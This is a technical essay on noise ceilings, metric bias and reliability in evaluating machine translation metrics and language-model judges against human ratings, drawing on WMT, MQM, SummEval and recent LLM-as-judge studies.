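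*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) tested the same metrics at both levels on nine programs that turn database entries into sentences. All the correlations between metrics and human ratings were statistically significant at the sentence level, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73, but only one was significant at the system level. This difference is mostly due to the number of data points, since a correlation across nine systems must be around 0.7 to be significant, even before adjusting for multiple tests.

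Shimorina concludes that the sentence-level correlations are low and that the field needs better metrics. That may be right, but each sentence had only three ratings on a three-point scale. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.40, the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the mean rating would be 0.82, and the best metric's correlation would be 89% of that.

### Unbiased people and stable metrics

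Wei and Jia start from the decision researchers usually have to make, choosing the better of two systems. They define a system's true quality as its average human score over unlimited segments and judgements. Human ratings are unbiased estimates of this quality by definition, but the estimate varies when the number of judgements is finite. A metric gives nearly the same result on any large test set, but it may consistently score the worse system higher.

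Suppose one system is truly 1 point better than another, and raters give 600 judgements to each. With the 2019 variance, the estimated difference has a standard error of 1.66 points, so the raters pick the wrong system 27% of the time. A metric that understates the better system's lead by half a point, with a standard error of 0.2, picks the wrong one less than 1% of the time. If the metric instead understated the lead by 1.2 points, it would be wrong 84% of the time, and a larger test set would make it wrong more often.

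To separate these kinds of error, Wei and Jia use a decomposition that Pedro Domingos published in 2000. For one pair of systems, the observed error is the probability that the metric and a finite human evaluation choose different winners:

observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

- Noise is the probability that the human evaluation picks the wrong system.
- Bias is 0 if the metric would pick the right system on an unlimited test set, and 1 if it would pick the wrong one.
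- Variance is the probability that the metric's choice on a finite test set differs from its choice on an unlimited one.
- c₀ is twice the probability that the metric is right, minus 1.
- c₁ is 1 if the bias is 0, and −1 if the bias is 1.

Noise in the human evaluation makes a good metric look worse and a bad one look better. Suppose human evaluations are wrong 10% of the time and a metric's choice changes on 5% of test sets. If the metric is unbiased, it is wrong 5% of the time, so c₀ is 0.90 and the observed error is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.14. If it is biased, it is wrong 95% of the time, so c₀ is −0.90 and the observed error is −0.90 × 0.10 + 1 − 0.05 = 0.86.

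Wei and Jia applied this to 1,324 pairs drawn from 261 systems that translated into English between 2016 and 2019. They estimated each part by repeatedly resampling the data. The table gives averages over all pairs, and the parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Compared with the human evaluation | Observed error | Noise part | Bias | Variance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human evaluation | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.7% |
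| BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| chrF | 12.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| TER | 18.4% | 0.2% | 17.3% | 0.9% |

A metric that always picked the truly better system would still disagree with the human evaluation on 4.7% of pairs. Its accuracy of 95.3% is equivalent to a noise ceiling, and Wei and Jia recommend that the WMT organisers publish this limit.

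BERTScore's observed error is 10.2%, and its true error is estimated at 8.6%. Simply subtracting 4.7% from the observed error would give 5.5%, which is too low because noise accounts for so little of the observed error. Where the human evaluation is uncertain, the metrics tend to be uncertain too, which brings c₀ close to zero.

The 8.6% figure has its own weakness, because resampling assumes that the system that won in the collected judgements is truly better. If the wrong system won, a metric that ranked the two systems correctly is counted as biased. This probably happened at least once, in the 2020 competition, when most metrics disagreed with the human evaluation about one pair of systems and a manual re-evaluation supported the metrics.

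### Two settings in which metrics win

The first setting is a small human evaluation. Across the WMT data, BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human judgements per system. Wei and Jia also compare it with a "perfect annotator", a hypothetical rater who gives every segment its true score. This rater's average still varies with the choice of segments, and BERTScore was as accurate as about 300 perfect judgements. One perfect judgement is therefore about as informative as two ordinary ones, which is consistent with the ratio of 830 to 371 in the 2019 variances.

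Metrics also have an advantage when two systems are nearly equal. Wei and Jia calculate that if two systems differ by 1 point, picking the better one with 90% accuracy takes at least 10,000 perfect judgements. At the 2019 noise level, it takes more than 22,000 ordinary judgements. Such small differences matter in practice, since the five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 were less than 3 points apart. The calculation treats the two systems' judgements as independent samples. If raters judge both systems on the same segments, differences in segment difficulty cancel out and fewer judgements are enough.

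BERTScore differences were statistically significant for more than half of the system pairs in which the human judgements showed no significant difference. But significance only means that the metric would probably rank the same system higher again, and a biased metric can consistently rank the wrong system higher.

The advantage depends on the metric having little bias. On a dataset of 17 summarisation systems, the best metric had an observed error of 29.6%, almost all of it bias, and no metric came close to the accuracy of even the smallest number of expert judgements that Wei and Jia considered. Their translation results also assume that crowdworkers, who supplied many of the WMT judgements, are unbiased. Professional linguists notice different problems, so a metric could have a different bias when measured against their judgements.

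### Why rankings and ties need a different limit

The square-root formula for the noise ceiling comes from adding variances and covariances. Many translation studies instead use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Noise affects tau only when it reverses a pair, which is more likely the closer the true scores are.

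For normally distributed scores without ties, a Pearson correlation of r corresponds to a tau of (2/π) × arcsin(r), with the angle in radians. In the table, we use this formula to compare the true ceiling for tau with the square root of the tau between two raters.

| Reliability of one rating | Pearson ceiling | Tau between two raters | Its square root | True tau ceiling | Pairs in the right order at the ceiling |
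|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 86% |

Dividing a metric's tau by the correct ceiling doesn't recover its tau with the true scores either. If a metric's Pearson correlation with the true scores is 0.80, its tau with them is 0.59. Against ratings with a reliability of 0.25, its tau would be 0.26, and dividing by the ceiling of 0.33 gives 0.79 instead of 0.59.

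Ties are another problem. WMT now relies mainly on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error and its severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes the usual scoring, which deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. All translations without a marked error get the same score, so good systems often tie. Most metrics, however, score to many decimal places and almost never produce a tie.

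Tie-calibrated accuracy, which WMT adopted for segments, counts a pair of translations as correct if the metric and the annotator agree on their order or on a tie. It treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen separately for each metric. When ties are common, even a useless metric can score well. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) includes a dummy metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. On English–Spanish data from 2024, it reached 61.0%, while the best real metric reached 69.2%.

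When there is no simple formula for the ceiling, researchers can have several people annotate the same translations and measure how well one annotation predicts another. This shows how well another annotator would do, which is an empirical reference for a metric tested against a single annotation, but a metric can exceed it.

As with the listeners' choices between speech clips, we can still put limits on how well a perfect metric could do. Suppose annotators choose between "better", "worse" and "tied" for each pair, and two of them give the same answer 58% of the time. A metric that always gave the most common answer for each pair would match an annotator's answer between 58% and 74% of the time. The 74% applies if annotators split 74%, 13% and 13% on every pair, because 0.74² + 2 × 0.13² ≈ 58%.

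### Ranking annotators among the metrics

For WMT 2023, professional translators annotated many of the same translations three times with MQM, and they disagreed considerably about individual segments. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had three experts annotate segments from that year's news data and measured how well they agreed on which of two translations scored higher. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.22 for Chinese–English and 0.23 for English–German. The researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder.

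Much of the noise came from uneven attention. When two systems made the same error, annotators marked it consistently only 27% of the time in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. Showing annotators both translations side by side raised these figures to 68% and 79%, and raised alpha to 0.25 and 0.36. Yet the system rankings were stable under every procedure, as we would expect if much of the noise averages out.

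Proietti and colleagues used the repeated annotations to rank human annotators alongside the metrics. On seven test sets from 2020 and from 2022 to 2024, they treated one set of MQM annotations as the truth and scored the other human annotations as if a metric had produced them. A single translator rarely annotates a whole test set, so each "human" in the ranking combines several people. Anyone who contributed to two of these combinations would inflate the agreement between them, so the researchers kept only segments whose annotators they could divide into groups with no members in common.

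The segment-level measure was tie-calibrated accuracy. The system-level measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently two evaluators prefer one system to another. For each pair of systems, a test on each evaluator's scores gives a p-value for whether one system is better than the other. The score for the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If the annotations give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.10, the metric scores 0.92 for that pair.

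The table shows selected results for 2023, in percent. The direct ratings are scores from 0 to 100 that professionals gave without marking errors. The top row shows the highest score by any metric in each column.

| | English–German, systems | English–German, segments | Chinese–English, systems | Chinese–English, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric | 94.5 | 62.5 | 93.2 | 54.6 |
| MQM, second round | 93.2 | 57.7 | 95.2 | 52.9 |
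| MQM, third round | 93.5 | 58.4 | 95.5 | 51.7 |
| Direct ratings | 91.2 | 46.8 | 86.3 | 39.4 |
| BLEU | 88.0 | 50.1 | 80.9 | 43.1 |

In both language pairs, the best metric predicted the reference annotations of segments better than another round of MQM did. For whole systems, MQM annotators did slightly better than the best metric in Chinese–English and slightly worse in English–German. Across all seven test sets, MQM annotators ranked consistently near the top only in 2020. The general result held when other human annotations served as the reference.

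Proietti and colleagues nevertheless consider it premature to claim human parity, for several reasons.

Tie-calibrated accuracy may be unfair to human evaluators. Earlier work found that it favours evaluators with continuous scores, whereas human scores take only a limited set of values. This could explain why humans rank much lower on segments than on systems.

Some annotations may also be poor. In English–German, a fourth MQM round reached 88.9% for systems, hardly better than BLEU, an old metric that counts matching word sequences. Sampling error also matters, because that test had only 145 segments. When the researchers dropped three sets of human annotations, which let them use 376 segments, the second MQM round rose from 57.7% to 60.0% and the third fell from 58.4% to 56.6%.

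The translations may be too easy to tell apart by style. In the 2024 English–Spanish test, a metric that doesn't use the source text reached 66.4% on segments, compared with 63.8% for a human evaluator who saw the source. Such a metric can measure how well a translation reads, but not whether it is accurate.

They worry most that a metric may rank higher because it has learned the habits of the annotators whose ratings serve as ground truth, rather than because it measures translation quality better. They cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers explicitly fitted it to the raters. In noise-ceiling terms, such a metric shares part of the raters' noise.

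Even without these problems, parity would leave room for improvement. The English–German annotators agreed with the reference on about 58% of pairs, so the limit for a metric is between 58% and 74%. The best metric's 62.5% could be near that limit or far below it.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, argue that counting pairs gives too much weight to trivial differences, because a missing comma can reverse the order of a pair as easily as a mistranslated sentence. They propose pairwise difference Pearson, which takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for every two translations of the same segment, then calculates one Pearson correlation over all these differences.

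On the 2023 English–German data, the two repeated MQM rounds ranked fifth and eighth by tie-calibrated accuracy, but first and second by the new measure, with scores of 0.568 and 0.548. The best metric scored 0.501. In Chinese–English, the annotators also ranked higher by the new measure, although a metric still came first.

This measure is a Pearson correlation, so the square-root formula applies if the annotators' errors are independent. With 0.56 as the reliability of a difference between two scores, the ceiling is 0.75. The best English–German metric reached 67% of that ceiling, so its scores would correlate at 0.67 with the true differences. The figure for one annotator would be 0.75, so the metric is close to matching a single annotator but falls short.

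The new ranking can't settle whether metrics have reached parity with people, because Dilanni and Deutsch justify their measure partly by the fact that it ranks people above metrics. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the ranking. When they added random noise to human scores, their measure changed less than tie-calibrated accuracy did. It also gave more weight to the kinds of error that annotators consider severe.

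But a few extreme scores can dominate it. In the 2024 English–German data, annotators marked 39 translations as so bad that they didn't count as translations, which took 25 points off each. An artificial metric that gave these 39 one score and every other translation a higher one would have scored 0.459, above the best real metric's 0.443. Two annotators who both notice the very bad translations will therefore agree well by this measure even if they disagree about everything else.

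### Letting annotators check the work

Human agreement also depends on how much care the annotation procedure allows. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review existing annotations of the 2023 news data and to add, change or delete errors. Some reviewed their own annotations and others reviewed a colleague's.

The researchers measured how often two sets of annotations with no annotator in common agreed on whether one translation was better than another, worse or tied. After review, agreement rose from 0.526 to as much as 0.573 in Chinese–English and from 0.572 to as much as 0.659 in English–German. Part of the gain may come from combining two people's work in one set, which reduces noise much as averaging does.

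Reviewers mainly found errors that the first pass had missed. Even translators who reviewed their own annotations added 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German, while deleting only about 10%. So some of the disagreement between annotators came from overlooked errors rather than different opinions about what makes a good translation.

Reviewers may accept whatever is already there. Riley and colleagues tested this by inserting false errors. Reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer kept 79%.

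The reviewed English–German agreement of 0.659 is higher than the 62.5% that the best metric reached in the ranking by Proietti and colleagues, but the two figures come from different segments, and the metric was predicting unreviewed annotations. Its accuracy would probably also rise against reviewed annotations, which contain less noise, so a fair comparison would have to rescore both metrics and people on the reviewed data.

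## Language models as judges: low ceilings and divided raters

General-purpose language models can score text without training on ratings. Researchers give the model an item, a list of criteria and a scale, and it returns a score. They call a model used this way a judge, and many now rely on judges to evaluate text written by other AI systems.

Researchers usually validate a judge like any other metric, by having people rate a sample of the same items. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all of them. Four trained raters scored only 60, on a scale from 1 to 5, with three raters for each interpretation. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between the five models but were often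 higher or lower than the human ratings.

With only 60 items, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.67, and a comparison of model averages has just five data points. The judge and the human raters also applied different criteria, with the judge scoring qualities such as faithfulness and correctness and the raters scoring accuracy, nuance and coherence. A judge that applied its own criteria perfectly could therefore still fall short of the ceiling.

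### What a median correlation of 0.69 leaves open

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical text. They compared 13 that reported a correlation between a judge and human experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Each correlation has a 95% confidence interval, but the interval reflects only sampling error. We would need the reliability of the expert ratings in each study to estimate how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to noise in those ratings.

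Even without an estimate of the ratings' reliability, we can put a lower bound on it. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' noise, the reliability is at least the square of the correlation, apart from sampling error. The median correlation of 0.69 therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.48. The judge would track the true scores perfectly if the reliability were exactly 0.48, but would miss about half of the true-score variance if the ratings contained no noise. The lowest correlation, 0.40, is compatible with any reliability above 0.16, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how good that judge is. Only the highest correlation, 0.94, gives a narrow range, because it implies a reliability of at least 0.88 and a corrected correlation between 0.94 and 1.

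Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. The low correlations are mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical text rated on several dimensions. For example, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.483 on counselling responses, while GPT-4 had one of 0.92 on a structured test of clinical skills. Models may well be worse at judging counselling, but experts probably disagree more about it too. If the counselling ratings had a reliability of 0.28 and the clinical-skills ratings 0.95, the corrected correlations would be 0.91 and 0.94.

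A judge's measured agreement also depends on the choice of human reference. Li and colleagues mention a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy when there are several. With three experts, a judge that independently matched each one 45% of the time would match at least one 83% of the time.

### Ceilings for tasks, occupations and job families

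Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, estimated the reliability of their human ratings and found it very low. In their survey, American workers rated AI-written responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The scale runs from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (superior quality without edits), and a 7 or higher counts as acceptable. They tested 33 combinations of models and prompts on 4,501 of these ratings.

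Many people want to use such judges to measure how well AI performs in whole occupations, so Lyu and Thompson also averaged the scores by task, occupation and job family. They estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting the workers in each group into halves. For occupations, the median correlation between halves was 0.049. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30.

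The table compares the ceilings with the correlations of one judge, a Qwen model further trained on other workers' ratings. The judge scored the responses either one at a time or in sets, usually of five responses to the same task. The percentages show each correlation as a share of its ceiling.

| Averages for | Reliability | Ceiling | Scored one at a time | Scored in sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
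| Tasks (515) | 0.065 | 0.25 | 0.215 (84%) | 0.096 (38%) |
| Occupations (307) | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.254 (83%) | 0.087 (29%) |
| Job families (21) | 0.731 | 0.85 | – | – |

The occupation averages are unreliable partly because each comes from so few workers. An occupation has about 15 ratings on average, from only about three workers who each rated about five responses, so a harsh worker lowers all five of those ratings. A job family's average uses about 200 ratings from about 40 workers, so one harsh worker affects it much less.

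A correlation of 0.254 is low but close to the estimated ceiling of 0.30. That estimate is very uncertain. Lyu and Thompson report an interval of 0.010 to 0.087 for the correlation between the halves, which corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. Dividing 0.254 by those ceilings gives corrected correlations from 1.81 down to 0.64, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

They also warn that 0.30 is not a universal bound on how well a judge can agree with the workers. Their calculation mixes disagreement between workers with differences between the sampled tasks. Each response has only one rating, so the two halves always contain different responses, and any difference in response quality counts as noise. But the judge scores the same responses that the workers rated, so it can predict part of what the calculation treats as noise.

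Suppose lasting differences between occupations make up 9% of the variance in the workers' averages, the quality of the sampled responses makes up 31%, and rater noise makes up the other 60%. A program that output only each occupation's long-run average would correlate with the workers' averages at √0.09 = 0.30. A judge that gave every sampled response its true score would reach √(0.09 + 0.31) = 0.63. The 83% in the table is therefore reliable only as a share of the lower limit, and the judge may have much more room to improve than that figure suggests. Finding the higher limit would require several workers to rate the same responses.

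The ceiling can't explain why the judge did so much worse when it scored responses in sets, because the workers' averages were the same both times. Lyu and Thompson suggest that the judge mostly ranked the responses within each set, which would give the sets similar ranges of scores and so similar averages. The share of the judge's variance between sets fell from 38% to 18%. Although scoring in sets worked less well for occupations, it raised the judge's correlation with ratings of individual responses from 0.214 to 0.263. The prompt for scoring in sets also included a rated example and asked for fewer judgements, so the sets may not be the only cause.

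For job families, the small number of families is a bigger problem than rater noise. With 21 data points, an observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.77.

We don't know the ceiling for individual responses. After Lyu and Thompson adjusted the judges' scores to fit the workers' scale, the best judge explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, a correlation of 0.29. That correlation would be 79% of the ceiling if one worker's rating were as unreliable as one rating in the street-safety study, and 41% if the reliability of one worker's rating were 0.50.

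Rater noise can explain a low correlation, but noise that averages zero doesn't shift the mean rating, so it can't explain why a judge's scores are too low on average. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses an average of 3.23 points lower than the workers did. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' shares ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

### Where people agree and where they don't

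A single ceiling for a whole dataset can also hide differences between items. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separated items that people agreed on from items that divided them. In MNLI, one of the paper's datasets, five people judged pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet judged each pair 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer.

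Over the whole dataset, the judge seemed to agree with the majority label slightly more than people agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 compared with 0.70. This comparison changes when the items are separated.

| People who chose the most common label | Share of items | Alpha, people with one another | Alpha, judge with majority | People matching the majority | Judge matching the majority |
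|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| 3 or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |

Measured by alpha, the judge's agreement with humans is well below the humans' agreement with each other on unanimous items, and far above it on the others. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion that judges approximate the human majority.

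As with the word-similarity ratings, much of the contrast comes from comparing two different things. The human alpha measures how well individuals agree with one another, while the judge's alpha measures how well the judge agrees with a majority, which is less noisy. When four of five people choose the same label, only six of the ten pairs agree, but each person matches the majority 80% of the time on average. The judge's 78% should be compared with this 80%, not with the 60% agreement between pairs. On this comparison, the judge is 11 points behind on unanimous items and roughly level elsewhere.

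Even this comparison slightly favors the human raters over the judge, because each person's own label counts toward the majority. The people in the top row also agree completely only because the researchers selected items on which they did. A sixth person would disagree with some of those labels.

The unanimous items are still the best place to look for the judge's own mistakes, because their ceiling is close to 1. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would choose one label for an item and 40% another. If five annotators agree, there is an 88% chance that they chose the more popular label. If the split is 80 to 20, the chance is 99.9%. A perfect judge would therefore match nearly all unanimous labels unless many of the items were closely split. Sonnet missed 11% of the unanimous labels in MNLI and 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset, and rater noise can explain only a small part of that. Unanimity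 among three annotators is weaker evidence, since the 88% falls to 77%.

When people are divided, on the other hand, even a useless judge can look good, as Elangovan and colleagues showed with simulated labels. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a random third answer always matches one of them. On such questions, the two people never agree with each other, but the random judge agrees with each of them 50% of the time.

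They found a similar pattern in SummEval, in which three experts rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. The judge here was Mistral Large, and the table gives its results for coherence.

| Summaries | Alpha among experts | Alpha, judge with experts' median | Rank correlation, judge with experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Experts unanimous (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Experts most divided (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

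The judge's alpha was lowest on the summaries that experts agreed about, although its rank correlation was highest there. This is probably because people agree most about very good and very bad summaries, and this judge avoided the ends of the scale. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, whereas the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. As a result, it gave many of the clearest cases the wrong score even though it put the summaries in a reasonable order.

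Elangovan and colleagues recommend using several measures and reporting results separately by how much the human raters agree. The resulting groups can be very small, however. In MT-Bench, a dataset of preferences between chatbots, they had only 26 comparisons of Alpaca and GPT-3.5 on which the raters were unanimous. GPT-4 matched 85% of these human choices, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.05. People had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of the comparisons, so chance agreement was already very high.

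### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

If people reasonably disagree about an item, a single correct score may not describe their opinions well. Elangovan and colleagues therefore also compare the spread of human ratings with the spread of the judge's ratings, in three steps.

1. Group the items by their median human rating.
2. In each group, calculate how often people gave each score and how often the judge did over its repeated runs.
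3. Measure the difference between these two distributions, and average it over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and M are the human and judge distributions and Q is their average, it is

JS = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P/Q) + ½ × Σ M × log₂(M/Q)

with both sums taken over the possible scores. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that in one group 20% of human ratings are 2, 60% are 3 and 20% are 4. A judge that always gives a 3 gets a divergence of 0.24, even though it always gives the group's median. This measure rewards a judge for reproducing the variety of human opinion, whereas a correlation with average ratings rewards it for finding the average.

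For coherence in SummEval, Mistral's divergence was 0.36 and Sonnet's was 0.51. On the unanimous summaries, both were about 0.70, which fits the explanation that the judges rarely use the right end of the scale.

Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide errors on individual items. If a judge gives a 4 to a few items that everyone rated 1, the distributions barely change. They recommend the divergence only as a supplement to other measures.

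The divergence also needs an equivalent of a noise ceiling. The human ratings in a group cluster around its median partly because the researchers formed the group from those same ratings. A new panel's ratings would spread out a little more, so their divergence from the first panel's would not be 0. Without knowing the divergence between panels, we can't tell how much of Mistral's 0.36 is due to the model.

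### Reliability coefficients that describe the test material

The reliability discussed so far is that of the human ratings. Some researchers also calculate reliability coefficients from the judge's own scores, which is cheaper because it needs no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these coefficients may provide almost no information about the judge.

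Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu worded the answers so that the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each answer contained each claim, and produced usable verdicts for 180 answers. Zhu calculated KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, which measures how consistently the ten checklist items rank the answers.

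KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. Since verdicts with no mistakes have nearly the same KR-20, the judge's 0.52 doesn't measure how reliably it scores.

The coefficient is low mainly because the answers don't differ much in how many claims they contain, which is the same range restriction seen in the speech ratings. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the observed 4.72%, and KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers were made more varied. A judge with a 10% error rate on one set of answers had a KR-20 of 0.451, nearly the same as the 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set.

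Mistakes can even raise KR-20. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they were concentrated in certain questions and answers. Errors that recur within an answer look like real differences between answers.

KR-20 would give a noise ceiling of 0.72, the square root of 0.523, which is too low because the judge's total scores correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals. KR-20 treats the choice of these ten claims as a source of noise, since a different ten might have ranked the answers differently. The judge and the answer key used the same ten, so that noise doesn't lower their correlation. For the same reason, the occupational judge isn't strictly limited to 0.30.

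Zhu found a similar problem with the dependability index, a coefficient for pass-or-fail decisions. At four pass marks, the judge made the correct decision for 90% to 96% of the answers, but the index was between 0.52 and 0.74. For the correct verdicts, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68.

These coefficients have already affected how researchers describe judges. Zhu criticises a paper by Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, although that reliability also depends on how much the scored samples differ. Anyone with correct labels can check for this problem by calculating the same coefficient from them. Error rates are more informative than the coefficient. For example, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it is clearly too lenient.

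### Running the judge again

Repeated runs on the same item measure how consistently a judge agrees with itself. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Elangovan and colleagues set it to 1.0 to encourage variation and ran each judge 20 times per item.

On the sentence pairs, Sonnet's alpha between runs was 0.96 or 0.97, and at least 0.93 on the pairs that divided people most. Ratings of summaries varied more. The table shows the results for coherence, including G-Eval, an earlier judge based on GPT-4.

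| Judge | Alpha between its own runs | Alpha with experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The most consistent judge agreed least with the experts. A judge with a fixed bias can easily repeat the same rating, so consistency between runs can't replace a comparison with human ratings.

Random variation between runs lowers a judge's correlation with people. Mistral's average over 20 runs correlated at 0.62 with the experts' average. If we treat Mistral's alpha of 0.78 as the reliability of one run, we would expect a single run to correlate at about 0.55.

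Averaging repeated scores helps little when the judge's errors are mostly systematic. Lyu and Thompson had the original Qwen model score the same responses five times and averaged the scores. The share of response pairs that the model ranked in the same order as the worker, counting ties as half, rose only from 0.634 to 0.639. Its average score rose from 1.58 points below the workers' average to 1.54 points below.

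Changing the prompt made far more difference. Across eight prompts for the same model, the average score was 0.72 to 2.01 points too low. Zhu therefore recommends measuring how much a judge's decisions vary with the wording of its prompt, since repeated runs with one prompt show only the randomness in the model's output.

The software that runs the model can also affect its scores. Lyu and Thompson repeated a test on a system that silently ignored an instruction to switch off the model's reasoning. Only 22.7% of the responses scored in sets received usable scores, and the scores for responses scored singly shifted without any error message.

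### High agreement and false positives

A stable bias becomes a problem when researchers use a judge to compare two systems. They often check that the judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run significance tests on its scores for the remaining data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to show that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect".

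For example, suppose two systems are equally good, and the true scores of their responses have a standard deviation of 1. A judge favours one system by 0.2 points, perhaps because that system writes longer answers. We score 200 responses from each system and test for a difference in mean scores at the usual 5% significance level.

| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Correlation with true scores | Chance of a false positive |
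|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 48% |

Both judges have the same bias, but the more accurate one has less random error, so its bias more often shows up in the test as a difference in quality. The bias hardly affects the correlation, because 0.2 points is small compared with the differences between responses. Testing more responses would make the problem worse, as it does for biased translation metrics.

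Arawjo also describes a real judge with "substantial agreement" that would have led a researcher to publish a false finding. The usual precautions, such as combining several judges and having two people rate a random subset, did not prevent it.

Rater noise can make it hard to tell whether a judge favours one system. When the trained Qwen judge scored responses in sets, the identity of the AI system that wrote a response accounted for 35% of the variance in the judge's scores, compared with 6% of the variance in the workers' ratings. Noise lowers the workers' percentage, so the gap may not be due to favouritism. If a single worker's rating had a reliability of 0.17, system identity would account for about 35% of the true-score variance in the workers' ratings too.

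Arawjo recommends correcting the judge with a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores everything, people rate a random subset, and the subset shows how far off the judge is:

corrected average = judge's average over all items + average of (human rating − judge's score) over the subset

Suppose the judge gives system A an average of 7.2 and system B an average of 7.0. On the human-rated subset, it overrates A by 0.5 and B by 0.1. The corrected averages are 6.7 and 6.9, so B is ahead. Human ratings alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but adding the judge's scores makes it more precise.

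That gain depends on r, the judge's raw correlation with the ratings, not on the correlation corrected for attenuation. With plenty of unrated items, a well-tuned correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²). In the occupational audit, r² was at most 0.085, so the standard error could shrink by at most 4.3%, and Lyu and Thompson found little or no gain. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

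Even a perfect judge can fail this rule, because it can't remove the noise from the human ratings. If each item gets one human rating with a reliability of 0.25, a perfect judge has an r² of only 0.25 and reduces the standard error by 13%. Collecting three ratings per item would raise its r² to 0.50 and satisfy the rule. But the same total number of ratings would then cover only a third as many items, and the corrected average would be no more precise.
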